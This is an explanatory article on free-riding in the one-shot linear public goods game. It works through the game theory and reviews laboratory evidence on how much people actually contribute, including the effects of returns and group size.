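# Free-riding in the one-shot public goods game: the theory and the laboratory evidence

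## What a public good is and how the laboratory game models it

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A streetlight is one example. If Bob pays for one outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her use of it does not dim it for him. A loaf of bread is both excludable and rival. Fish in the open sea are rival, since every boat's catch leaves less for the next, but it is hard to keep anyone from fishing. Paul Samuelson, who is usually credited with bringing the idea into modern economics, based his 1954 definition on non-rivalry alone, and Richard Musgrave proposed non-excludability a few years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

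Non-excludability causes the free-rider problem. People who will enjoy a good whether or not they contribute have a reason to leave the contributing to others. Free-riding means contributing nothing while sharing in what others contribute. If everybody does this, the good is not provided, though all of them would be better off if they had all contributed. Clean air is an everyday example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that one person's pollution makes no noticeable difference. Each person can therefore go on polluting and breathe whatever clean air the others provide.

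Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, turned this into a general claim about groups. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for a shared goal, even one they all agree on, unless somebody compels them or offers them a separate reward. He gave taxes as an example, since no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

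### The game as a participant meets it

Olson's claim about how people behave is hard to test with streetlights or clean air because nobody knows how much each household values them. A household that contributes to a streetlight may simply value it at more than it paid, and one that refuses may not want it. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the good's value to each person in cash. The usual tool is the linear public goods game, which many papers call the voluntary contribution mechanism.

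*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, describes a very simple version. Four students each receive $5. Without talking, each puts some amount between $0 and $5 into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who gave what. Everyone learns the total, but only the experimenter knows the individual amounts. Each student goes home with whatever they held back plus a quarter of the doubled pot.

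If every student gives either everything or nothing, the take-home amounts are these:

| Students who give $5 | Each giver takes home | Each free-rider takes home |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $10.00 | no free-riders |
| Three | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| Two | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| One | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| None | no givers | $5.00 |

When all four players contribute, each earns twice as much as when all four free-ride. But a player earns the most by free-riding while the other three contribute, and the least by contributing while the other three free-ride.

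Newer experiments replace the envelopes with a computer screen and two accounts. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 100 units of experimental money. Participants kept the units in their private account. Each unit they moved to the group account paid every member, themselves included, 0.4 units in one version of the experiment and 0.8 in another. Before deciding, participants worked through numerical examples and had to answer a quiz correctly, including questions on how much a unit in the group account takes out of the private account and how much it earns each member. The decision screen repeated the return from the group account, and participants were not told what the others in their group had done.

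Ledyard counted at least twelve design choices in even the envelope version, including the number of players, whether they sit face to face, and how much the experimenter adds to the pot. For each of the twelve, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on how much people give. It is therefore risky to compare average contributions between two experiments that differ in several of these ways.

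### The payoff formula

One line of algebra covers all these versions:

own earnings = *w* − *g* + *a* × *G*

Here *w* is the player's endowment (the money or tokens they start with), *g* is the player's contribution, and *G* is the group's total contribution, including *g*. *a* is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), which is what each member, including the contributor, earns from one unit in the group account.

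If the experimenter multiplies the pot *G* by *m* and divides it equally among *n* players, each player receives *m* × *G* ÷ *n*, so the return *a* is *m* ÷ *n*. Ledyard's four students with a doubled pot have *a* = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. For every $1 a student gives, that student gets back 50 cents and the other three receive $1.50 between them. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) used groups of three and multipliers from 1.1 to 2.5, which gives returns from 0.367 to 0.833. The return depends on group size as well as the multiplier. In a ten-player example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experimenter again doubles the pot, but *a* is only 0.2, so a player who gives €1 gets back 20 cents.

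The return must lie between 1 ÷ *n* and 1, so that each unit given leaves the giver with less money but the group as a whole with more. If the return were above 1, players would profit from giving and have no reason to free-ride. If it were below 1 ÷ *n* (which means a multiplier below 1), giving would shrink the group's money, and nobody would have a reason to want contributions.

"Linear" means that every unit contributed brings the same return. Many real public goods come in lumps instead. To adapt another of the encyclopedia's examples, suppose a radio station costs 150 to build and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If Sally has already put in 75, Bob gains 25 by adding the other 75 and nothing by refusing, so he contributes even if he is perfectly selfish. A linear game has no such tipping point, because no single contribution decides whether the good is provided.

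Because the game is linear, giving loses the giver money in a group of any size when *a* is below 1. This also rules out the exception Olson allowed for small groups, in which he thought some voluntary provision quite possible. In *Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments*, Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005) ran the game with groups of only two people and returns of 0.6 and 0.8, and a player who wanted to earn the most in a round still did best by giving nothing.

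### Dominant strategy, Nash equilibrium, Pareto efficiency

A dominant strategy is a choice that pays a player more than any other choice, whatever the others do. For a student in Ledyard's example who cares only about their own earnings, the dominant strategy is to give nothing, since each $1 they give returns only 50 cents to them, however much the others give.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. All four students leaving their envelopes empty is a Nash equilibrium, because a student who switched to giving $5 while the others gave nothing would go home with $2.50 instead of $5. If all four give $5, they are not in equilibrium, because any student could keep their $5 and leave with $12.50 instead of $10. In this game, unlike many others, a student can play their part in the equilibrium without guessing what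 the others will do, which makes the prediction that nobody gives unusually firm.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome makes someone better off and no one worse off. Four empty envelopes are not Pareto efficient, because four full ones would give every student $10 instead of $5. Four full envelopes are Pareto efficient. Three full envelopes and one empty one are too, because the three givers can earn more only if the free-rider earns less, and Pareto efficiency is not a standard of fairness. Four full envelopes produce the most money in total and split it equally, so Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, call full contribution by everyone the *symmetric* Pareto efficient outcome.

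Social scientists call a situation like this a social dilemma. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. The public goods game extends it to more players and, usually, to a range of possible contributions.

### Playing once, and playing once over and over

In the game described above, each person decides once, with no earlier or later rounds. Experimenters have often repeated the game instead. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames ran the first linear public goods experiments, published in 1981, as single decisions and saw little of the free-riding they predicted. According to Andreoni and Croson, one response was that people need practice to learn which choice earns them the most. Repetition provides that practice and also yields many decisions from each participant.

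Repetition, however, can give even someone who cares only about money a reason to contribute. A person who will play ten rounds with the same three people may give early to encourage them to give later. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tried to separate the effect of practice from this kind of strategy. One set of participants stayed in fixed groups of five for ten rounds, while the experimenter reshuffled twenty others into new groups of five after every round. Economists have since called these arrangements partner matching and stranger matching. Strangers may still meet again by chance, so some experimenters use perfect stranger matching, which rules that out.

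| Procedure | Who is in the group | What could carry over between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | People who meet once, for one choice | Nothing |
| Perfect stranger matching | New people every round, never the same person twice | Experience of earlier rounds |
| Random stranger matching | A new random draw every round, repeat meetings possible | Experience, and some chance of meeting again |
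| Partner matching | The same people every round | Experience, reputation, and attempts to influence later giving |

In this literature, "one-shot" can refer to any of the first three rows. Andreoni and Croson describe stranger matching as a "repeated single-shot" design, and much of the evidence called one-shot comes from people who decided many times. For example, the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues has "one-shot" in its full title, but participants played ten rounds with new partners each time, after two practice rounds. As they played, average contributions fell from 38 to 17 percent of the endowment at the lowest return and from 68 to 61 percent at the highest. Because of this decline, averages over the ten rounds are a poor guide to what people do when they decide once.

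The researchers recognised this and also analysed the first round separately. That helps, but it may not fully solve the problem, because people who know that nine more rounds are coming may think differently from the start, as Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) argue in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*. They raise a similar worry about experiments that first use the strategy method, in which each player states in advance a contribution for every possible average contribution of the others. Working through that list could influence the ordinary decision that follows.

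Comparisons of partners with strangers have not shown a consistent effect of the matching procedure. Andreoni and Croson tallied thirteen such comparisons. Partners gave more in five, strangers gave more in four, and there was no difference in the other four. Botelho and colleagues made a comparison closer to the present question, between random and perfect strangers, with 180 students at the University of Central Florida who played ten rounds in pairs. They estimated that perfect strangers were about 30 percentage points more likely to give nothing.

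That would be a large effect, but the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 60 points. The sessions also differed in other ways. Both sessions with the lower return used perfect strangers, and the perfect-stranger sessions drew on pools of 24 to 26 people, compared with 6 to 16 for the random-stranger sessions. Botelho and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically, which is weaker than holding them constant. They also mention an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which perfect and random strangers behaved much alike. On this evidence, random re-matching may leave some people acting as if they will meet again, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

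### Why the game suits the question

A player who understands the linear public goods game, plays it once and cares only about their own earnings gives nothing. People who decide once typically give 40 to 50 percent of their endowment, so many of them must either misjudge how their choice affects their earnings or care about something besides those earnings. They might care about the other players' income, the pleasure of giving, fairness, or what the experimenter will think of them.

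This inference requires that the game be played only once. With partner matching, where the same group plays every round, a player who cares only about money might contribute early to encourage others to contribute later, so an early contribution need not reflect generosity or misunderstanding. Donations to real public goods are even harder to interpret, because the donor may want the good itself, such as a streetlight.

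The game alone cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. A student who puts in $3 out of kindness and one who does so because the doubling sounded like a good deal hand over identical envelopes. Mistakes also don't cancel out, as they might in other settings, because nobody can give less than zero. Any error by a player who means to earn the most money therefore shows up as a contribution.

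## Why contributing nothing is the dominant strategy

Each of Ledyard's four students does best with an empty envelope, and contributing nothing is also each player's best choice in every linear public goods game whose return *a* lies between 1 ÷ *n* and 1. An example from EconPort's *Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, makes the proof easier to follow. Four players (*n* = 4) start with 20 tokens each (*w* = 20), and every token in the group account pays each player 0.4 tokens (*a* = 0.4).

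### The proof

Take one player's earnings and split the group's total into the player's own contribution, *g*, and the sum the other players give, *H*:

own earnings = *w* − *g* + *a* × (*g* + *H*) = *w* + *a* × *H* − (1 − *a*) × *g*

The experimenter sets *w* and the other players determine *H*, so the player controls only the last term, (*a* − 1)*g*. When *a* is below 1, each unit the player contributes lowers their own earnings by 1 − *a*, which is 0.6 tokens in the example. The player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others contribute.

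The size of the deduction does not depend on *H*, so giving nothing is the player's best choice whatever the others give, which makes it the dominant strategy. The others' contributions raise the player's earnings by the same amount whether or not the player gives. The table shows what one player earns in the example.

| The player gives | The other three give 0 in total | The other three give 30 in total | The other three give 60 in total |
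|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

In every column, each extra 10 tokens given costs the player 6.

The game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gives. Anyone giving a positive amount could earn more by cutting it to zero, and if nobody is giving, a player who started would lose 0.6 tokens on each token given. Choosing at random does not produce another equilibrium, because a player who sometimes gives would earn more on average by never giving.

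The second line of algebra adds up the earnings of all *n* players:

group earnings = *n* × *w* + (*n* × *a* − 1) × *G*

Each unit given changes the group's earnings by *na* − 1, so the group gains whenever *a* is above 1 ÷ *n*. In the example, a player who gives one token loses it from their private account, and all four players receive 0.4 each, so the group gains 0.6. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) derives the same formula in terms of the multiplier and concludes that the total is highest only when everyone gives everything. In the example, the total rises from 80 tokens when nobody gives to 128 when everyone gives everything, or from 20 to 32 each. Every player prefers 32 to 20, so the equilibrium, in which nobody gives, is Pareto inefficient.

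Each player gains *w* × (*na* − 1) when the group moves from no contributions to full contributions. With the 100-unit endowments that Struwe and colleagues used, this gain is 60 units at a return of 0.4 and 220 at 0.8.

Free-riding is dominant at both returns, but the temptation is stronger at the lower one, and *Selfishness Level* provides a measure of it. Suppose the experimenter paid every player, on top of their own earnings, a fixed share of the group's total earnings. The selfishness level is the smallest share that would make full contribution an equilibrium. It is 100 percent in the four-player example and about 9 percent when the return is 0.8. If the multiplier stays the same and the group grows, the share rises, because each player gets back less of what they give.

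### The link to the prisoner's dilemma

If players can give only everything or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with several players. Collins (2022) describes the two-person version in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Whatever the other does, each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, yet each serves four more years if both confess than if both stay silent.

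According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), a linear public goods game among *n* people is equivalent to each person playing a donation game with each of the other *n* − 1. The donation game is a simple two-person prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up some payoff so that the partner gains a larger amount.

In the example, a player who gives all 20 tokens loses 12 after the return, and each of the other three players gains 8. This is equivalent to playing a donation game with each of them, in which the player pays 4 to give the partner 8. If both players in a donation game give, each gains 4. If neither gives, neither gains anything. If only one gives, the giver loses 4 and the other gains 8.

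These numbers determine every outcome of the four-player game. If three players give everything and one free-rides, the free-rider gains 8 against each giver and ends with 44. Each giver gains 4 against each of the other two givers, loses 4 against the free-rider and ends with 24. If only one player gives, that player loses 4 against each of the three free-riders and ends with 8, while each free-rider gains 8 and ends with 28.

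The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a contribution in the public goods game costs the giver the same amount whatever the others do, which isn't true of prisoner's dilemmas in general. Andrea saves one year by confessing if Bryan stays silent and five if he confesses, whereas a contributor in the public goods example always loses 0.6 per token.

### The smallest group that gains by giving together

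Contributors can earn more than they would if nobody gave, even when some players give nothing. If *k* players give everything and the rest give nothing, each giver earns *a* × *k* × *w*, which is more than *w* when *k* is larger than 1 ÷ *a*. In the example, 1 ÷ *a* is 2.5, so three givers are enough. They earn 24 each, whereas two givers would earn only 16 each.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, define the minimal profitable coalition as the smallest share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to break even. They credit the idea to a 1993 book by Douglas Davis and Charles Holt. In their experiments, 50 people had to contribute in full to break even in groups of 60 with a return of 0.02, while 25 were enough in groups of 100 with a return of 0.04.

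Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, calculated how much the others must give for a contributor to end up no worse off than if nobody had given anything. For each token the contributor gives, the others must together give (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* tokens. In the example, that is 1.5 tokens from the other three together, or half a token each.

These figures show how much mutual giving it takes to beat mutual free-riding, but they give no single player a reason to contribute. Suppose three players have agreed to contribute all their tokens and the fourth has not. Each of the three expects to earn 24. If one of them keeps their tokens, the other two still contribute 40 in total, and the defector earns 20 + 16 = 36. The agreement therefore unravels, even though all three prefer it to no agreement.

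The three players could sustain full contribution if they could sign a binding contract that took effect only when all three signed. Each would earn 24 with the contract and 20 without it, and so would sign. But the one-shot game does not include the extra move of signing a contract.

### How the result changes with the payoffs

The player's interest conflicts with the group's only when the return *a* is between 1 ÷ *n* and 1. With a return of 1.2, giving everything is dominant and is also best for the group. With four players and a return of 0.2, giving nothing is still dominant, but it is also efficient, because four full contributors end with 16 each instead of 20. At *a* = 1 a player earns the same whatever they give, and at *a* = 1 ÷ *n* giving only moves money between players.

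Diminishing returns from the group account can remove the dominant strategy. Suppose each of the first 10 tokens in the account pays every member 1.2 tokens, and each later token pays 0.4. A player who expects the others to give nothing should give 10, ending with 22 instead of 20, but one who expects them to give 10 or more should give nothing. In equilibrium the group gives exactly 10 tokens in total. Any split of the 10 is an equilibrium, including one in which a single player contributes all 10 and ends with 22 while the other three end with 32.

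Everyone would like somebody else to pay, just as each driver in a game of chicken would like the other to swerve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Luc Bovens's suggestion that such games are best seen as chicken with many players. The group still gives too little, since all four would earn 40 if they gave everything. Diminishing returns stop zero from being the dominant contribution only if the return starts above 1. If the first token pays each member 0.8 and later ones pay less, zero stays dominant because each token still costs its giver money.

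A threshold also removes the dominant strategy. Suppose the group account pays each member 24 tokens if it receives at least 60, and otherwise pays nothing and refunds no contributions. If the other three players give exactly 40, a player earns 24 by giving 20 and 20 by giving nothing. But the player does better by giving nothing if the others give less than 40, because the group would still miss the threshold, or if they give 60, because the group has already reached it.

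This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody gives. In the other, contributions add up to exactly 60, for example 15 each, which leaves every player with 29. The second kind is Pareto efficient but hard to reach, because the players must hit the total without talking. The encyclopedia gives the example of 25 supporters of a candidate deciding whether to vote when 13 votes win. One person's vote matters only if exactly 12 of the others vote. In a large group, a member may reasonably conclude that this is too unlikely to justify contributing, so a threshold can leave people free-riding even where free-riding isn't dominant.

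### Playing a known number of rounds

If everyone knows which round is the last, repetition gives selfish players no reason to contribute early, though it seems to. The standard argument for this is called backward induction.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other. But once the first harvest is in, the farmer who got help has nothing to gain from returning it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

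Suppose the four players in the example play ten rounds, each receiving 20 new tokens every round. Round 10 is the last, so it is the same as the single-decision game, and everyone gives nothing whatever happened before. In round 9, players know that nobody will give in round 10 regardless of what they do now, so they give nothing in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. Each player earns 200 tokens over the ten rounds, but would have earned 320 if everyone had contributed everything.

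This argument is much less secure than the one for a single decision. In round 10 a player only has to understand their own payoffs. In round 9 they must also be confident that the others will give nothing in round 10, whatever happens in round 9. In round 8 they must be confident that the others are confident of that, and by round 1 this chain of beliefs is nine steps long. According to the encyclopedia, players must also keep expecting everybody to behave rationally next time, even after many rounds in which people did not.

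In a repeated game, even a slight suspicion that some of the others will reciprocate can lead a player who cares only about money to contribute in the early rounds and stop near the end. In the example, a token given early costs the giver 0.6, so she profits if it leads the other three to give more than 1.5 extra tokens between them in later rounds.

If nobody knows which round is the last, backward induction cannot start. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance *p* of another, and that all four players follow the same rule: give everything until someone gives less, then give nothing for good. A player who breaks the rule by giving nothing earns 44 in that round and 20 in each later one, instead of 32 in every round. Following the rule earns at least as much on average whenever *p* is one half or more. Everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.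 Laboratory studies usually announce the number of rounds, and in a single-decision game *p* is zero.

### "I get some of it back"

The proof already counts the part of a contribution that comes back to the contributor through the group account, which people often raise as an objection when they first hear the proof. A player who contributes 20 tokens gets 8 back, while a player who keeps them has all 20. The return reduces the gain from free-riding but doesn't eliminate it as long as *a* is below 1.

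To a player who cares only about their own earnings, a token is worth 1 in the private account and 0.4 in the group account. The group account can look like the better investment because a token there produces 1.6 in total, but 1.2 of that goes to the other players.

A third version wrongly compares the final payoff with the starting 20. If the others give 60, a player who gives everything ends with 32, which is more than 20, but a player who gives nothing ends with 44. If the others give 30, a full contributor gets back exactly the 20 they put in and may feel that contributing was free, but it cost them 12, because they would have ended with 32 by giving nothing.

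### "If everyone reasons like me, we should all give"

The other argument for contributing, which philosophers call the symmetry argument, is harder to answer. The argument is that the players face identical payoffs and are equally rational, so they will all reach the same conclusion and give the same amount. If each gives *g* tokens, each earns 20 + 0.6 × *g*, which is highest when all of them give everything. So a rational player should give everything.

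In this simple form the argument defeats itself, because a player who could be sure that the other three had reasoned their way to giving 20 would earn 12 more by keeping their own tokens. Collins makes this objection in the two-person case, where Andrea's decision to stay silent is not stable because she does better by confessing once she is confident that Bryan will stay silent. The premise that all rational players reach the same conclusion doesn't favour contributing either, since it is equally true if they all conclude that they should give nothing.

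The argument becomes stronger if it rests on probability. A player doesn't have to be certain that the others will match their choice. It may be enough that a match is likely. Collins works this out for the two prisoners and finds that silence gives Andrea the shorter expected sentence if the chance of a match is above about 71 percent. The same can be done for the four-player game when the choice is all or nothing. Let *m* be the chance that any one of the others chooses as this player does. Then:

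expected earnings from giving everything = 8 + 24 × *m*

expected earnings from giving nothing = 44 − 24 × *m*

Giving has the higher expected payoff when *m* is above 75 percent. More generally, each of the others must be over 50 percentage points more likely to give when this player gives than when this player does not.

In the extreme case, both players reason the same way. The Alignment Forum's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes twins who know this about each other and decide in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Many people feel that a twin who defects has made a mistake, since the other will almost certainly defect too, leaving each with $1,000.

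The usual reply is that neither twin's choice can affect the other's, and whatever the other does, defecting pays $1,000 more. Likewise, in the public goods game, a player earns 12 more by keeping everything than by giving everything, whatever total *H* the other three players give. The player's own choice may be evidence about *H*, as a person's taste in music is evidence about their friends' taste, but changing that choice doesn't change *H*. On this view, the expected earnings above are calculated with the wrong probabilities, because the calculation treats evidence about the others' choices as influence over them.

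The encyclopedia connects this dispute to Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the second box. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both pays a thousand dollars more, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person should go by what an act causes or by what it is evidence for.

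This dispute doesn't affect the proof. A dominant strategy is one that pays more for each fixed set of choices by the others, and nobody in the dispute denies that giving nothing does. They disagree about whether a rational person should always choose it. Those who say no make an exception only where people's choices are closely linked, which is unlikely among strangers in a laboratory. Ledyard reports that in a typical experiment some people give everything, some nothing and others part of their money. With choices this varied, one person's decision to give is little evidence of what three strangers will do, and certainly isn't grounds for expecting a gap of 50 percentage points.

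The argument also has a moral version, that a person should not do what they could not want everybody to do. That may be a good reason to contribute, but it doesn't show that contributing earns the player more.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that a player cares only about their own money, since one who values the others' earnings may gain from giving. It also assumes that the player knows what a token is worth in each account and that their choice will not affect what the others give.

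These are strong assumptions about motives and understanding, but the proof needs little else. Players' attitudes to risk don't matter, because giving nothing pays more whatever the others do. Players also don't have to think each other rational or selfish, or know each other's payoffs. Isaac and colleagues did not tell participants how many tokens the others had or what a token earned in the others' private accounts, but keeping every token was still the dominant choice in any one round. Backward induction, by contrast, requires most of this knowledge about the other players.

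## What people contribute when they decide only once

People who decide once contribute far more than the theory predicts. *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reported twelve single-decision experiments, some first published in 1979 and 1980. In nearly all of them, participants contributed a large part of their money. By the early 1990s, the usual summary of such research was that people contribute 40 to 60 percent of what they have. It has been much harder to establish what raises or lowers that share.

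### The early experiments

Marwell and Ames ran their experiments by telephone and mail. In the basic experiment, 32 high-school students from Madison, Wisconsin, each had 225 tokens. A token in the private account earned its owner one cent. A token in the group account earned an average of 2.2 cents, split equally among 80 people, so a student who contributed a dollar's worth of tokens got back less than three cents. An experimenter phoned each student, went over the instructions until the student understood them, gave the student a day or two to think, and then phoned again for the decision.

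The students gave 42 percent of their tokens. Marwell and Ames also ran a variant in which the group account paid almost nothing until contributions reached a threshold. They had sent this variant to seven experts, six of them economists. Six made predictions, and five of those said theory predicted contributions of zero or close to it. On average, the experts guessed that people would actually give about 20 percent, but participants in that variant gave 51 percent.

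| What Marwell and Ames changed | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| Nothing (basic experiment) | 42% |
| Some students had more tokens, or a larger share of the group's earnings | 53% |
| Threshold in the group account | 51% |
| Same people deciding a second time, stakes doubled | 47% |
| Stakes five times as high | 28–35% |
| Two chances to invest, with news of the group's total in between | 46–50% |
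| Group earnings had to go on something for a shared dormitory floor | 84% |
| Economics graduate students, stakes doubled | 20% |

The basic experiment had flaws. Only 32 students took part, so the group of 80 did not exist, and there is no way of knowing how many students believed it did. The group account also paid in steps, with each member receiving another 55 cents for every 2,000 tokens contributed. A student who thought the group was just short of a step could therefore gain by giving up to 54 tokens to reach it. But the average gift was 94 tokens, and a gift of that size always lost the giver money.

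Higher stakes probably reduced giving. When every payment was five times as large, a student could earn up to $33.25, and contributions fell to about a third of the tokens. That figure is uncertain because some new interviewers got different results from the experienced ones. Even so, a student who gave 70 tokens at these stakes gave up $3.50 without knowing whether anyone else would do the same.

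The economics students gave less than half as much as the high-school students. The doubled stakes probably don't explain the difference, since the students who decided a second time also had doubled stakes and gave 47 percent. Age probably doesn't either, since college students gave 49 percent in one of the experiments with two chances to invest. The economics students had barely begun their courses, and only two of the 32 could name the theory behind the experiment, so they were probably not just applying what they had been taught. Perhaps people who think a lot about money are more likely to study economics. The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but it rests on 32 people in each group. Later comparisons of economics students with others, mostly in different games, have had conflicting results.

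The only difference Marwell and Ames found between large and small contributors was that the people who gave most said both that they had been concerned with fairness and that a fair contribution was a large one. More than three-quarters of the non-economists thought it fair to give about half or more. Over a third of the economists either refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify. Participants answered these questions after deciding how much to give, so some may have described whatever they had just done as fair.

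### How much people differ

Individual contributions vary widely around the average of 42 percent, and most people give neither everything nor nothing. In the basic experiment the average was 94 tokens and the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, was 67. Isaac and colleagues plotted the first-round choices of people in groups of 100 and found no clusters at zero or at the maximum. Struwe and colleagues also found widely scattered choices, and concluded that fixed rules such as "give nothing", "give half" or "give everything" could not account for most of them.

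In some experiments almost nobody free-rides. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, gave each member of a four-person group ten tokens and one decision. Between 1 and 5 percent gave nothing, depending on how long they had to decide. People with no time limit gave 66 percent of their tokens on average, well above what Struwe and colleagues found. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but the gap is a reason not to treat 40 to 50 percent as a constant of human behaviour.

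### Doubling the return

A higher return reduces the giver's loss and increases the others' gain, so it should raise contributions if people weigh one against the other. Struwe and colleagues tested this with groups of four and returns of 0.4 and 0.8. The Austrian participants each had 100 units, worth €2. Giving all of them at the lower return cost a participant €1.20 and gave the other three members €2.40 between them, compared with €0.40 and €4.80 at the higher return.

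The main study had 952 participants, each of whom saw only one return and made only one contribution. They included 232 members of the British public and 240 Austrian students, all online, and another 244 Austrian students in a laboratory. The other 236, also from the British public, took part in a check on the order of the questions. Some participants at the higher return had 50 units instead of 100, so that full cooperation would earn each group member 160 units, the same as with 100 units and a return of 0.4.

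Average contributions were between 40 and 50 percent of the endowment throughout. They were 0.7 percentage points lower when the return was doubled and the endowment stayed at 100 (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to +5.0), and 4.7 points higher with the halved endowment (−0.9 to +10.3). Earlier experiments, in which people expected to play several rounds, had found first-round differences of 17 to 30 points for comparable increases in the return. These results are very hard to reconcile with an effect that large, but they are compatible with a small one. None of the three samples showed a significant change when analysed alone, but this is weaker evidence because a single sample could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 14 points.

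Before contributing, participants guessed how much the others would give on average, and earned up to £1.50 or €1.50 for accuracy. They guessed between 39 and 49 percent, which was about right, and their guesses hardly changed with the return either. People who expected more from the others gave more themselves, and this link was equally strong at both returns. Struwe and colleagues suggest that contributions stayed about the same because expectations did. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why people did not expect others to give more when giving cost so much less. Asking for the contribution before the guess did not change the overall result.

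Struwe and colleagues ran the main study as a follow-up to their own earlier, more complicated experiment, whose results had surprised them. That experiment put 1,280 people in groups of eight. Four members of each group could contribute, and the other four could not but still benefited from the contributions. Contributors gave about the same at a return of 0.8 as at 0.4, whether the other four were passive or could send them money.

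In one version the four beneficiaries could pay to raise the return, and in 62 of 80 groups they paid enough to raise it all the way from 0.4 to 0.8. Contributors in those groups gave 2.5 points more than contributors in the remaining groups, a difference well within the margin of error. Struwe and colleagues interpret the beneficiaries as looking ahead to the contributors' decisions, whereas the contributors moved last and had no later decisions to consider. But the beneficiaries had a simpler reason to pay, since doubling the return doubled what they earned from each unit given, even if they expected the contributors to give no more than before.

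### Why another experiment found the opposite

Van den Berg and colleagues tested twelve returns with 648 American online workers in groups of three. In the first round, average contributions were 30 percentage points higher at the highest return than at the lowest. Their fitted curve for that round rises steeply and then flattens, with 80 percent of the increase coming below a return of 0.57 and 90 percent below 0.63.

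Struwe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the later rounds, since a high return makes it cheaper to give early in the hope of encouraging others. Changing partners every round should have removed most of this motive. But Van den Berg and colleagues ran their sessions with 18 people at a time, and each participant had two partners in each of ten rounds, which makes 20 pairings with only 17 other people. Unless people were also matched across sessions, some participants must have met the same person twice, though they may not have worked this out.

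Struwe and colleagues cite two prisoner's dilemma studies that count against this explanation. In both, people decided once, and cooperation rose strongly with the gains from it. So people who decide once can respond to incentives, at least when they have only two options.

Another possible explanation is that people notice the return only when they can compare it with another. In many experiments the same person faces several returns, and the contrast may suggest that they should behave differently. That could explain some of the older findings, but not this one, because each of van den Berg's participants saw only one return. Contributions also responded to the return in an experiment that asked for one ordinary contribution after a strategy-method stage, perhaps because that stage had prompted people to think harder about the incentives.

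Struwe and colleagues recruited their British sample through the platform Prolific, while van den Berg and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a 2021 comparison of prisoner's dilemmas described by Struwe and colleagues, people from Prolific barely responded to changes in the incentives, unlike students in a laboratory. But the laboratory students in Struwe and colleagues' own study did not respond either, so the platform can't fully explain the lack of response. Small stakes don't explain it, since the experiment that found a response had smaller stakes of five points a round, worth ten cents.

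Another possibility involves the value of a contributed unit to the whole group, which is the return multiplied by the group's size. In van den Berg's groups of three, a unit was worth 1.1 at the lowest return, so contributing 100 units would gain the group only 10. In Struwe's groups of four, a unit was worth 1.6 even at the lower return. In van den Berg's groups, a unit was worth 1.6 at a return of 0.53, and most of the rise in contributions had occurred by that point.

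People may care whether giving clearly benefits the group but respond little to increases in the benefit beyond that point. On van den Berg's curve, raising a unit's value to the group above 1.6 would add at most about ten points to contributions, which is near the limit of what Struwe and colleagues could detect. Neither experiment tests this idea, and it can be at most a partial explanation, but it also fits the older experiments with groups of four, which typically compared individual returns of 0.3 and 0.75. At 0.3, a unit is worth only 1.2 to the group.

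### Larger groups

Experiments on group size are a rough test of that idea. If the return stays the same while the group grows, giving costs the giver as much as before but brings the group more. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked four German laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, so even the first-round figures below may include some attempts to influence others.

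| Group size | Return | Value of one unit to the group | First-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39% |
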